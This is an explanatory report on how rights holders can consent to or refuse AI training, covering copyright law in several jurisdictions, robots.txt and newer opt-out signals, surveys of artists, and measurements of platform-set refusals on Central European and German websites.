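# Consent to AI training: which rights holders can use opt-outs, licences and collective schemes

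## What does consent to AI training involve, and what does it demand of a rights holder?

Consent to AI training is a rights holder's decision to permit or refuse the use of a work to build an artificial intelligence model. The rights holder is the person or organisation that owns the copyright in the work, or a related right such as the one EU law gives to press publishers. Companies train chatbots, image generators and music generators on enormous collections of such works, many of them copied from the public web. Few of the people who made the works have dealt with those companies.

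An opt-out rule lets developers train on a work unless its rights holder objects, while an opt-in rule makes them wait until the rights holder agrees. To object, the rights holder must find a valid form of objection and attach it to the work. To agree, they must negotiate a licence and check that the developer keeps to it. Consent capacity is the knowledge, control, money, records and bargaining power needed to do this effectively. A newspaper company with a legal department has plenty of it, but somebody who posts drawings on a social network may have almost none.

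### From web page to model

Web pages usually enter training data through a crawler, a program that fetches pages automatically. Some AI developers run their own crawlers, and many also use pages collected by others. The best-known supplier is Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes archives of the web. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) describes it as the main source of web data for training. A developer can therefore train on pages from a site that blocks its own crawler, if the archive contains them.

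Developers then filter the text, removing duplicates, spam and anything they judge to be poor, and copy the rest into a dataset in a form the training software can read. A legal analysis on Verfassungsblog (2025) treats this copying, the status of the finished model and the status of its output as three separate issues.

Training starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which are random at first. The developer repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error in the results and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, as the U.S. Copyright Office explained in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025).

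A work can also reach a chatbot's users without any training. In retrieval-augmented generation, the chatbot searches the web after the user asks a question and composes its answer from the pages it finds. Google's Gemini answers questions about the news this way, as the Court of Justice of the EU noted in *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release on the first generative AI case to reach it. Site owners can change their minds about allowing retrieval, because once they block the crawler, new answers can't draw on a fresh copy of the page.

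### Why withdrawal comes too late

Training is different because it combines the influence of all the data in the same numbers. The Copyright Office illustrates machine learning with a company that predicts its sales from its advertising budget. Suppose the company fits a straight line to three years of monthly figures. The result is two numbers, a slope and a starting level, and every month affects both. Last March's contribution can't be picked out of the slope, so the company can remove it only by fitting the line again without that month. A large language model has billions of such numbers, so fitting it again is very expensive.

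*Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) summarises a September 2024 meeting where engineers, publishers and AI companies discussed consent to AI training. The Internet Architecture Board, which looks after the internet's long-term technical design, hosted the meeting. A model uses all its weights for every task, so a developer cannot honour a condition such as "no military uses" for one author's work inside a general-purpose model. The developer can leave the work out of training or build a separate model for each combination of conditions, but AI companies are reluctant to do either.

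If a rights holder objects after a model has been trained, the developer can still leave the work out of its next model and filter the current model's output so that it does not repeat the work word for word. The objection does not change the current model's weights or remove copies that other people have already downloaded from an archive. Some participants in the workshop noticed that opt-out rules therefore protect new work better than work already online. Work that went online before its author had heard of language models carried no objection, so developers could treat it as available.

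### Whose permission is it?

The rights holder owns the work, and the site owner controls the web domain where it appears, including the files and server rules that crawlers encounter there. A platform is a company that hosts other people's posts or websites. On a social network, the platform is also the site owner, but a small shop may have its own domain and leave the technical files to the platform that hosts its site.

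Even the rights in one article can have several owners. Like Company, a Hungarian web publisher, brought the suit against Google that led to the Court of Justice case. According to Rijo (2026) in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, it confirmed at the hearing that it claims no copyright in its articles. The company relies instead on the separate right of press publishers.

Each consent mechanism records the decision of whoever operates it, and that is often somebody other than the rights holder.

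| Mechanism | Who operates it | Whose decision it records |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt, a text file that asks crawlers to keep away from some or all of a site | The site owner, or the platform that writes the file | The operator's, for everything at that address |
| Metadata inside an image or other file | Whoever prepares the file | That person's, for that copy, until someone strips the metadata |
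| Registry of works | Whoever enters the work | The registrant's, for every copy the registry can recognise |
| Direct licence | The author, publisher or platform that signs it | The signatory's, which may rest on rights that authors gave away earlier |
| Collective licence | A collective management organisation, which licenses for many rights holders at once | The members', through the mandate they gave; some laws extend it to non-members |

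A robots.txt file is a location-based opt-out, which covers content at a particular web address but not copies elsewhere. A registry entry is a work-based opt-out, which is meant to apply to the work wherever it appears. Nottingham and Krishnan's account of the workshop identifies problems with every technical option. The administrator of a site with many contributors may not let them express their own preferences. Embedded metadata travels with a picture, but sites routinely strip it to shrink files or protect privacy, and plain text cannot hold it. Registries work well in closed fields such as commercial music but have struggled at the scale of the web.

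Lawenda uses the term "delegated consent" for a signal that a platform or other intermediary sets on behalf of its users. The signal may match what the users want, but an AI developer cannot tell from the signal alone.

### What the law assumes when nobody objects

European Union law treats a rights holder's silence as permission for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital content. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive allows copying of lawfully accessible works for this purpose unless the rights holder has reserved that use. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the Court of Justice in November that this exception generally covers AI training, though he cautioned that some of his views on the point were provisional. The judges have yet to rule, and his advice does not bind them.

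The default is still unsettled in the United States, as *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) confirmed on 5 November. Developers rely on fair use, a doctrine that excuses some copying without permission. Two district court rulings from June 2025 were limited to the facts of their cases, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled on AI training for the first time and rejected the fair use defence, Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports. But that case concerned a legal search engine, and the judges were careful to distinguish it from generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

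The United Kingdom also has an exception for text and data mining, but only for non-commercial research, according to the Intellectual Property Office's *Exceptions to copyright* (2014). A company that copies works in Britain to train a commercial model therefore needs permission in principle. The government favoured an EU-style opt-out from December 2024 until 18 March 2026. By October it had not announced what regulation would follow, as a committee chair complained in the House of Commons letter *AI and copyright* (2026). In August, replying to Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, ministers had promised not to change copyright law until they were confident the change would work. The courts may not settle the matter soon either. Getty Images took its case against the image-generator company Stability AI to the Court of Appeal in November, but Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal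 won't address all UK AI copyright questions* explains the limits of that appeal. Australia is considering an opt-out like the one Britain dropped, according to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026).

Japan is among the most permissive countries. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since 2019, permits copying for data analysis, including for commercial purposes, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the work itself and the copying does not unreasonably harm the copyright owner. The article contains no general right to opt out.

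In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta funded, Biga (2026) gives transaction costs as a reason for a legislature to choose opt-out. If a developer had to ask every owner first, Biga argues, too many people would hold a veto and much of the material would go unused. This is a real problem, since a training set can draw on millions of owners. But opt-out moves a good part of the work to the rights holders, each of whom must find out about the rule, apply it and check the result.

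### Six resources

Lawenda draws on research into the digital divide, which found that differences in skill and use persist even after nearly everyone has internet access. Similar differences are likely with consent to AI training, because using a right that is formally open to everyone still depends on six things.

1. The rights holder has to know that the mechanism exists. Publishers at the 2024 workshop had to ask each AI company separately how to opt out of its products, then keep watch for new companies and changed policies.

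2. Control over the place of publication comes next, because whoever runs the site decides what crawlers find there.

3. Without some means of monitoring use, a refusal is a request that nobody checks. Like Company alleged that Google had trained Gemini on its articles, and Szpunar found nothing to support the assumption. That was one of his reasons for calling the training questions hypothetical.

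4. Lawyers and administration cost money, and disputes are slow. Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, the maker of the legal search engine, in 2020, and the appeals court did not reject Ross's appeal until 2026. Ross had shut its platform down in 2021, blaming the cost of the litigation.

5. A rights holder needs records that identify the works. A study for the European Commission, described in Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*, recommends digital fingerprints computed from the content itself, partly because so many works circulate without metadata. A fingerprint can match copies under other file names, but somebody still has to know which works are theirs and register them.

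6. Bargaining power decides whether permission is worth anything. One AI company at the workshop was relaxed about refusals because "there are plenty of tokens available", tokens being the fragments of text that models process. A single author who walks away from such a buyer costs it next to nothing.

Money can buy legal advice, better records and some monitoring. It buys much less control over a platform that belongs to someone else.

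### Three rights holders

Three invented cases illustrate the differences. The first is a large newspaper group that owns its domains, employs lawyers and engineers, keeps a catalogued archive and publishes news that AI companies want every day. It is vulnerable because other sites carry copies of its articles and because it needs search traffic, which makes it wary of blocking a crawler that serves both search and AI.

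A freelance illustrator owns the copyright in her drawings and posts them on other people's platforms. She cannot edit the platforms' robots.txt files, and strangers repost her pictures without her name. Respondents described a similar problem to the British government, saying that under its opt-out plan individuals and small firms could not keep up with objecting to so many copies on so many platforms.

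The community archive holds letters, recordings and old newspapers in a language with few speakers. Two or three volunteers run its website, so it controls its web address. It often does not own the copyright in what it publishes, and its paperwork from donors is incomplete. Its advantage is scarcity, because it may be one of very few sources for a developer who wants a model to handle that language well.

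### When silence is a choice

Most websites do not opt out. Lawenda crawled sites under five national domains in October 2026 and found objections on 0.70% of German sites and 3.82% of Czech sites, with the other three domains in between. The owners of the remaining sites should not all be counted as people who wanted to refuse but could not.

Some rights holders have good reasons to leave their work open to AI training. Lawenda suggests that small sites may want to remain visible in AI search. In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) speak for Public Knowledge and Creative Commons, which defend a shared stock of knowledge open to everyone. Many people publish under open licences because they share that aim. The archive's volunteers might be glad of a chatbot that works in their language. Biga warns that strict rules could leave whole countries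 without models that reflect their own culture.

Some rights holders may also fail to object because they are resigned. Lawenda cites research in which protective behaviour online depended less on skill than on attitudes such as cynicism about privacy. Someone who knows how to object but thinks it pointless has in a sense chosen not to, but has hardly endorsed training.

So a missing opt-out is decent evidence of a preference only when the rights holder knew about the option, controlled the means of using it and could expect it to work. The newspaper group usually knows about the option and controls the means of using it. The illustrator may only know about it, so we can infer very little about what she wants from her silence. Refusals should be interpreted with the same care, since a platform may have set them without asking the rights holders.

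## Who can refuse AI training through robots.txt?

The most widely used way to object to AI training is robots.txt, a plain text file that a site owner places at the top level of a domain. Site owners have used it since 1994, at first mainly to keep crawlers from overloading their servers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, published a formal specification for the protocol in 2022. A crawler that follows the protocol reads the file before fetching anything else from the site, but compliance is voluntary.

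### Reading the file

An invented newspaper might use this one:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

The file has three groups. Each starts with one or more User-agent lines, which name crawlers, followed by rules about paths, the part of a web address after the domain name. Googlebot is the crawler for Google's search engine. Every path starts with a slash, so `Allow: /` lets Googlebot fetch the whole site. GPTBot collects training data for OpenAI and CCBot collects pages for Common Crawl, and the newspaper uses `Disallow: /` to ask both to fetch nothing. The asterisk stands for every crawler the file does not name, and the newspaper asks these to stay out of its drafts.

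A crawler follows only the group of rules that fits it best. Googlebot has its own group, so the rule about drafts does not apply to it, which the newspaper probably did not intend. Specialists make mistakes with these files too. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) estimates that software from an earlier research project misread about one file in ten.

Suppose another company launches a training crawler called NewBot. The asterisk rule covers it, so it may copy everything except the drafts until the newspaper learns its name and adds it. The newspaper could change the last rule to `Disallow: /`, but that would also block every search engine and archive it had not listed. Fewer than 2% of the popular sites that Liu and colleagues examined had such a rule. They used a list of 24 names linked to AI. OpenAI had three: GPTBot for training, ChatGPT-User for pages that a chatbot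 fetches to answer a question, and OAI-SearchBot for its search engine.

Some names in robots.txt refer to a use of pages rather than a crawler. Googlebot collects pages for both search and AI, so a site owner who wants to stay in the search results but out of training writes a rule for "Google-Extended". According to Rijo's *Explaining Google-Extended* (2026), this rule covers the training of Gemini models and the retrieval of pages for Gemini's answers, but not AI Overviews or AI Mode, the AI-written answers inside Google Search. Google announced a separate control for those in June 2026, in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. According to Google's *Changelog*, the company reworded its description of Google-Extended in April 2025 after feedback from publishers, then gave Google-Extended its own page in November 2026 to explain it better. If publishers needed that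 much help, someone who runs a website as a sideline is unlikely to get the rule right.

Robots.txt is only a location-based opt-out because no line in the file names a work or an author. If a news aggregator republishes a newspaper's article, the aggregator's file governs that copy. Changes to the file also do not apply retroactively. *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2025), a proposed extension of the protocol, specifies that a new preference counts only after a crawler has fetched the new file and then fetched the page again. A developer also cannot tell whose preference the file records. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) warns that the file identifies only a server as the source.

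### The search for a single signal

A single robots.txt line that applied to every AI developer would spare site owners most of the work of keeping these lists. The IETF set up its AI Preferences working group nearly two years ago to develop one, and the group split the work between two drafts.

Keller and Thomson's draft defines the uses that a site owner can allow or refuse. "AI training" means using a work to change the learned parameters of a generative model. "AI use" means feeding such a model a work that the user did not supply directly, as in retrieval. "Search" means selecting pages and sending people to them. If the site owner states no preference for a use, the preference is "unknown", and the draft leaves developers to choose a default.

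Under Illyes and Thomson's draft, a site owner could refuse AI training by adding a line such as `Content-Usage: train-ai=n` to robots.txt, or by having the server send the same line with each page. Crawlers could still be allowed to fetch the page. Under the existing rules, keeping a page out of training usually means blocking the crawler altogether.

The group has stalled over definitions. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that it has nearly agreed on how to define training and, after more heated argument, has provisionally settled most of the definition of search. It still disagrees about how to define AI use. The September 2026 draft carries a notice in capital letters that its contents do not reflect consensus. It is also an open question whether a developer who distributes a model must pass on the preferences attached to its training data.

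Keller and Thomson's draft defines search to include links, titles and excerpts that help a reader judge a result, but not summaries. An AI-written summary above the search results would therefore count as AI use, and a site could refuse to appear in it while keeping its ordinary listing. Many publishers would like that choice, and search companies have good commercial reasons to dislike it. But the draft would also let search companies train models on a site's pages if the owner allows search, provided those models are used only for search.

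Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had meanwhile published its own vocabulary, Content Signals. It has three terms: `search`, `ai-input` for feeding a page to a model that is answering a question, and `ai-train`. A site owner might write `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no`. Cloudflare proposed the vocabulary to the IETF in October 2025 in *Vocabulary For Expressing Content Signals*, which would have placed the three terms within automated processing, a broader category in the working group's draft at the time. The group has since dropped that category, and its three current categories are close to Cloudflare's. The spelling still differs, so a developer who wants to respect both has to recognise `ai-train=no` and `train-ai=n` as the same refusal.

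Both schemes have a practical weakness because they add a new kind of line to robots.txt. Google's software discards any line it does not recognise (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*). A site owner can publish the line today, but it has no effect on a crawler until the developer updates that crawler to recognise it.

### The token of October 2026

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each announced support for a signal that avoids this weakness. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic, who had written the specification, told the working group the same day that his company had started to implement it. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces Kelley's example:

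```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The name in the example is a token that stands for a use rather than a crawler. It is much like Google-Extended, except that every company can read it. The group is written like one for a crawler, so existing software can already find it by name and apply its rules, which leaves developers less to change. In the example, the site owner refuses training on everything except the press kit. Where two rules fit the same path, the longer one applies.

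Sasson points out that the asterisk never covers the token, and that existing rules for named crawlers do not count towards it. A newspaper that has blocked crawlers by name for three years has therefore expressed no shared preference until it adds these lines.

None of the companies named 30 October as the starting date. OpenAI describes its plans in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*. Google stated its intentions in a note added to its crawler documentation, which Rijo quotes along with the Microsoft and Anthropic announcements.

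| Company | When it will honour the token | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No date; work has begun | Nothing announced |
| Google | Early 2027 | The token also keeps a site out of Gemini answers that draw on web pages |
| Microsoft | From 1 February 2027 | Site owners get separate choices on training and retrieval; two older opt-out tags stop working on 1 March 2027 |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Nothing; its existing crawler controls stay |

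So companies will interpret the same three lines differently. Google treats the token as a Google-Extended rule, which covers retrieval as well as training. The community archive can't use the token to refuse only training if it wants to appear, with a link, when somebody asks Gemini about its language. Microsoft lets site owners decide about training, retrieval or both without losing their place in Bing's search results, according to the announcement quoted in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026).

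From March, Microsoft's older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, will no longer keep a page out of its AI training. A site owner who relies on them and misses the change will lose an opt-out without having touched the site. Rijo and Sasson both give 1 March as the retirement date, but *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives 1 February.

The token is not an IETF standard. Anyone can submit a draft like Kelley's, and the IETF receives more than a thousand a year. The working group had not considered this one when the companies made their announcements. Cooper thinks that may not matter much, because if the largest developers read the token and enough site owners use it, it will become the usual signal whatever the IETF decides.

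She is more critical of the scope of Kelley's draft. It has no equivalent token for search, although Google and Microsoft, which run nearly the whole web search market, could have made "search yes, training no" simple to declare. It also leaves out retrieval, for which AI companies now need fresh pages every day. The newspaper group cares at least as much about retrieval as about training, because an AI answer that summarises this morning's story can replace a visit to its site.

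Abu-Fadel collected further complaints from publishers. Alex Springer, technical lead of the publisher coalition SPUR, said the companies' backing of a draft before the IETF had reviewed it was "the antithesis" of the standards process. He also objected that the draft treats training as permitted unless a publisher refuses. He is right about the practical effect, but a file format can do little to change it, because the law determines what a developer may do when a rights holder has not expressed a preference.

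Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that represents independent publishers, called the token "window dressing" but still counted it as one more tool. The more serious objection is that the companies have not promised to stop buying pages from third-party scrapers or using Common Crawl, an archive that supplies so much training data. Meta has not committed to the token.

Abu-Fadel also cites the low share of crawler requests that are for robots.txt, but this is not evidence that the crawlers ignore the file. The analytics firm ScalePost counted about a billion requests from the four companies' crawlers to more than 50 publisher properties in 30 days, and only 0.15% were for robots.txt. A crawler may reuse its copy of the file for up to 24 hours, so it doesn't need to request it often. Even so, 0.15% of a billion is 1.5 million requests, or nearly a thousand a day for each property on average.

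The token mainly saves two of the six resources that consent requires, knowledge and money. A site owner has to learn only one name and no longer has to follow every crawler launch or pay somebody to do so. Only someone who can edit the file can add the token, so rights holders who lacked that control still lack it. The token gives rights holders no means of monitoring, and it doesn't help with their records because it covers an address rather than a work. Their bargaining power hardly changes, because a developer that could do without a small site's pages in September can still do without them.

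### What artists know about robots.txt

Google once told the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for copyright and patents, that all the parties involved in robots.txt, "chiefly, web publishers", were very familiar with it. That may well be true of web publishers, but Liu and colleagues asked artists how familiar they were with it.

The researchers recruited participants through artists' social circles and professional networks, including private chat groups, and asked them to pass the survey on. After removing poor answers, they had 203 responses. About two thirds of respondents considered themselves professional artists, and 87% earned money from their art. More than half lived in North America and a quarter in Europe.

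Of the artists surveyed, 79% expected AI-generated art to have at least a moderate effect on their job security, and 83% had already taken action in response. The most popular measure was Glaze, a tool that alters an image slightly to make it harder for a model to learn the artist's style. Others posted less work, posted it at low resolution or left platforms that gave them no protection. When told about a mechanism for keeping crawlers off their sites, over 97% wanted to use it.

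Of 203 people, 119 (59%) had never heard of robots.txt. Only 38 knew about the file and had a personal website to put it on, and 11 of them had used it. Among the other 27, the most common reason for not using it was not knowing how. Nine of the 38 said they had no control over their site's file, and five said they also posted on platforms where their own file had no effect.

After reading a short description of robots.txt, 113 of the 119 newcomers understood the basic idea, and 75% of those 113 said they would probably adopt it. However, 77% of the newcomers doubted that AI companies would comply. If copyright did not stop the companies, one participant asked, "why would a polite notice on a website?" Liu and colleagues tested compliance and found that most large developers' training crawlers did comply.

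These respondents do not represent artists in general. Around 120 of the 203 used Glaze, a high share for a specialised tool, and Shawn Shan and Ben Zhao, who co-wrote the paper, had helped to develop it. People who reach a survey through networks connected to Glaze have probably thought more about AI than most artists. The figures on demand are therefore likely to be too high. Less engaged artists presumably know even less about robots.txt than these respondents did. The researchers acknowledge that artists in Europe may know more, since EU law gives them a reason to.

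### What their hosts let them do

The same team then looked at what artists had done. They took 1,182 personal websites from the member lists of two American artists' associations and identified the company hosting each one. They then opened accounts with the eight most popular services, counting free and paid Wix separately, to see what a customer could change.

| Host | Share of artists' sites | What the artist can change | Sites whose file disallows any AI crawler |
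|---|---|---|---|
| Squarespace | 20.7% | One button adds rules for ten AI crawlers | 17% |
| ArtStation | 20.4% | Nothing | 0% |
| Wix, paid | 9.3% | The whole file | 0% |
| Adobe Portfolio | 4.8% | Rules for search engines only | 0% |
| Wix, free | 3.5% | Nothing | 0% |
| Weebly | 3.1% | Rules for search engines only | 0% |
| Shopify | 1.7% | Nothing | 0% |
| Carbonmade | 1.5% | Nothing; the host disallows two AI crawlers for everybody | 100% |

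Only Squarespace and paid Wix gave artists a way to refuse AI training through robots.txt, and together they hosted 30% of the sites. On Squarespace, 49 artists had used the opt-out button. The paper gives this rate as 17% both times, although it counts 293 Squarespace sites in one place and puts them at 20.7% of the sample, or about 245, in another. Nobody on paid Wix had edited robots.txt. About 4% of all 1,182 sites therefore carried a refusal that an artist had made through one of these hosts.

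Some services with a zero in the last column still restricted AI crawlers. ArtStation and Carbonmade required all automated visitors to pass a test, and Weebly blocked two AI crawlers by name. The companies made these decisions without giving artists a say.

Liu and colleagues compare the 17% with the 75% who had told them they would probably adopt robots.txt, and blame the gap on ignorance and bad design. Part of the gap must also come from comparing different artists, and from the fact that saying you would do something is easier than doing it. Still, the difference between the two hosts supports the point about design. No one used Wix's interface, which offered complete control but confused even the researchers, while one in six Squarespace customers used its single button, which offered much less control.

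Squarespace promised users of its button that "your site won't be scanned to train AI models", but the button only added the names of ten crawlers to the site's robots.txt file. Squarespace did not mention the file or list the crawlers. An artist who pressed the button might reasonably have thought their site was protected, although Liu and colleagues listed 24 crawlers and any crawler could ignore the file.

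The October token would fix the short list if Squarespace added it to the button. It would do little for artists on ArtStation unless ArtStation acted. For most of the people in this audit, a simpler robots.txt would make their host's job easier but wouldn't change their own position.

### Tags on pages and files

Several existing signals attach to a page or an image. These would suit the illustrator better, because she could refuse AI training on her own drawings without controlling the whole domain.

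DeviantArt, an online art community, proposed two tags, `noai` and `noimageai`, that go in the code of an individual web page. When Liu and colleagues checked the 10,000 most popular sites in October 2024, 17 had `noai` and 16 had `noimageai`. An artist who hosts her own site can add the tags, but on a platform she fills in a form and the platform generates the code. Using the tags therefore requires nearly the same control over a site as using robots.txt.

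The company Spawning AI offers another file, ai.txt. Image datasets often consist of links, and developers download the pictures later. Developers are meant to read ai.txt when they download the pictures, so an artist can still withdraw a picture that is already linked in a dataset. But as with robots.txt, she can use it only if she can add files to the website that hosts the picture.

An opt-out can be stored in an image's metadata. Since 2023 the photo standard of the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a technical body for the news industry, has included a field in which a photographer can prohibit all data mining or only generative AI training. A photo agency can use software to fill in the field for its whole catalogue, but an illustrator has to know that the field exists, own a program that can write it and remember to use it for each drawing. A platform may remove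 the metadata on upload, and a screenshot never contains it. Illyes and Thomson add that every file format needs its own method.

The IETF drafts would give such tags more force because they cover conflicts between a file's preferences and a website's. Under Keller and Thomson's rule for combining preferences, the most restrictive one applies unless the developer has another way to resolve the conflict. If an illustrator's platform allowed training but she refused it in her drawing's metadata, her refusal would apply. By the same rule, an illustrator who wanted models to learn from her drawings could not override her platform's refusal.

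## Who decides when a platform controls the website?

Many site owners have never written a robots.txt file. The company that hosts the site or supplies its software writes one for them, often using the same file for thousands of customers. Lawenda set out to measure how many refusals of AI training come from site owners and how many from these companies.

### Tracing refusals to their source

Lawenda took every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain that Common Crawl had recorded between July and September 2026, and added some Polish domains from older records. In October his crawler tried them all, and 3,445,751 sites responded. It collected each site's robots.txt file, the tags and headers of its home page, and a few other files that can hold an opt-out. He counted a site as opting out if it kept a known generative AI crawler off the whole domain, carried a signal such as `ai-train=no`,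 or stated an objection in words. He did not count sites that simply blocked all crawlers, since such a rule may have nothing to do with AI.

He found refusals on 45,837 sites, or 1.3% of them. He then compared the files with one another and with the templates used by vendors, the companies that host websites or supply their software.

| Source of the refusal | How Lawenda recognised it | Share of refusals |
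|---|---|---|
| Vendor default | Matches the template of a vendor that refuses unless the customer changes the setting | 78% in the Czech Republic, 71% in Slovakia, 15% to 20% in the other three countries |
| Vendor option | Matches a template that the customer has to switch on | 13% in Poland, at most 3% elsewhere |
| Shared file | Matches no template but is identical on two or more refusing sites, which suggests a plugin or a copied list | The remainder |
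| Individual file | Matches nothing else | 58% in Germany, 51% in Hungary, 42% in Poland, 22% in Slovakia |

Fewer owners wrote their own refusal than the last row suggests. About 43% of the individual files looked machine-generated, and many differed from another site's file only in blank lines or the domain name. When Lawenda ignored such differences, between 0.23% and 0.44% of sites had a unique refusal.

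To check his count, Lawenda had a language model label 300 sites without access to his results, and its labels matched his on whether the site refused in 299 cases. This is good support for the number of refusals. It is weaker support for his findings on who wrote them, because identifying the writer depends on how many vendor templates Lawenda knew.

The list of domains also leaves out most sites that block Common Crawl's crawler, because Common Crawl obeys robots.txt. Slovakia's registry is the only one of the five that publishes all its domains, and Lawenda drew 10,000 of them at random. Of the 7,787 that responded, 4.30% refused AI training, compared with 2.94% of the Slovak sites on the Common Crawl list. Defaults accounted for 30% of refusals in the random sample, compared with 71% on the list. The Czech figure of 78% would probably fall too if somebody could draw the same kind of sample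 there.

### Settings that start on and settings that start off

The largest differences in the study are between vendors that refuse for their customers and vendors that leave customers to find the setting.

| Vendor | Setting at the start | Share of its sites that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, a Polish platform for online shops | On | 95.2% |
| Shoptet, a platform for online shops with most of its customers in the Czech Republic and Slovakia | On | 60.3% of Czech, 62.4% of Slovak and 67.0% of Hungarian shops |
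| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Off | 0.32% to 2.09%, depending on the country |
| Squarespace | Off | 0.19% |

PixelX, a German hosting company, also refuses by default. Lawenda could identify its customers only by this refusal, so he could not calculate what share of the company's customers the refusal covers.

The Cloudflare figure is too low. Its managed file blocks Common Crawl's crawler, so sites that use it tend to be missing from the list, as were 46 of the 47 such sites in the random Slovak sample. But correcting for this can't close the gap. Those 47 sites would be 60% of Cloudflare's Slovak customers only if the company served about 1% of the country's sites. In *Your site, your rules*, Cloudflare's July 2026 announcement of new controls, Lee and Becker put the company's share of all web domains at more than 20%. A small percentage can also be a large number of people. In September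 2025, Cloudflare (2025) counted more than 3.8 million domains using the managed file to refuse training.

Motivation also matters. The American artists in the previous section used Squarespace's button on about 17% of their sites, nearly 90 times the rate Lawenda found among Squarespace customers overall. The two studies cover different countries and years, but the artists had an obvious reason to look for the setting. Other customers had not known it existed. When word spread that Squarespace left sites open to AI crawlers unless the owner objected, one customer called the default "very shady", according to Website Builder Expert's *Squarespace Users Stir Over AI Data Opt-Out Setting*.

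### Ten thousand Czech shops

The Czech Republic had the highest refusal rate of the five countries, at 3.82%. Most of those refusals are a single line that Shoptet adds to its customers' robots.txt files: `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no`.

Shoptet offers three settings, for search, AI answers and AI training, and the owner can allow each use, disallow it or leave it unset. Its help pages say that by default search is allowed, AI answers are unset and AI training is disallowed, which produces exactly that line. A trial shop opened on 5 November 2026 had the same values already selected. Lawenda also looked up old copies of 25 shops' files, and on 23 of them the line had appeared between a capture in August and the next one in September. Shoptet most likely released the feature to every shop at once, since 23 owners are unlikely to have found the same setting independently within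 a few weeks.

Without this template, the Czech rate would fall to 0.84%. The template seems to account for about ten thousand shops, judging by the size of the Czech list. The same company's platform explains most of the difference between countries. Czech sites refused 3.24 percentage points more often than German ones, but the difference shrank to 0.33 points after Lawenda adjusted for each site's platform. The Slovak difference shrank from 2.36 points to 0.38. Slovakia's copyright law words the opt-out differently from the Czech law, so the shared platform is a better explanation than the law, though five countries are too few to separate the two properly.

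The evidence for this has two weaknesses. Lawenda identifies Shoptet shops by other parts of the same robots.txt file that contains the refusal, so a shop that has replaced the whole file counts as having no platform. This makes the platform's effect look somewhat larger than it is. Also, nearly 39% of Czech Shoptet shops have no refusal line. Some of their owners may have cleared the setting, but Lawenda does not establish how many.

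The shops' refusals may also have little effect for now, because a crawler that doesn't recognise Content Signals ignores the line and the Shoptet template doesn't disallow any AI crawler by name. Shoptet could add the October token to every shop in one release. The Czech publishers' trade association, Unie vydavatelů, instead explains in its 2026 rules how a site operator can refuse by adding a group for an invented crawler called "MachineLearning". Its members have to add the group site by site, which suits a newspaper with a technical department much better than a one-person shop.

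### Popular sites refuse more often

Lawenda found that sites on Tranco, a ranking of the web's most popular domains, refused between 3.6 and 13 times as often as other sites from the same country. Among the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000, 31.3% refused, compared with 0.70% of German sites overall.

Owners of popular sites may refuse more often partly because they have more money and staff, but popularity is a poor measure of resources. Two people may run a popular site, and a rich manufacturer may have a site that few people visit. Popular sites also have more content that AI developers want, and their owners are more likely to have followed the public debate about training. Lawenda did not measure the owners' resources or wishes.

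He did find that the ratio was lowest in the Czech Republic and Slovakia, where thousands of small shops refuse by default. When he removed the files that match vendor templates, the lowest national ratio rose from 3.6 to 6.5. So a default can bring the refusal rate of small sites much closer to that of large ones, whatever caused the difference.

### Deciding for people who would never act

A default supplies two of the six resources that consent requires, namely knowledge and the labour of using it. A shopkeeper who has never heard of text and data mining still has a refusal in place from the first day, at no cost. This is the best argument for defaults for anyone who thinks silence is a bad guide to what people want.

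The objection is that the platform then decides, and can decide either way. Springnest's *Choosing how AI tools may use your content*, a help page for another website platform, describes three tick boxes like Shoptet's, but all three start ticked, including the one for training. The app builder GoodBarber used to generate a robots.txt file that let in every crawler, as its *Read, cite, train* told customers when it gave them a choice. WordPress, the free software behind a large share of the world's websites, has been slow to add its own setting. jeherve's request for one, in *Reading Settings*, was still awaiting review nearly two years later.

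A vendor can also misjudge what its customers need. Most shopkeepers want AI assistants to recommend their products. Maho's *AI and crawlers*, the manual for another shop program, warns that refusing AI answers "usually costs you traffic", so Maho allows AI answers by default and blocks only training. IdoSell has a single switch for AI robots and blocks them until the merchant sets it to yes. A merchant who wants to appear in a chatbot's answers may not realise that the switch exists.

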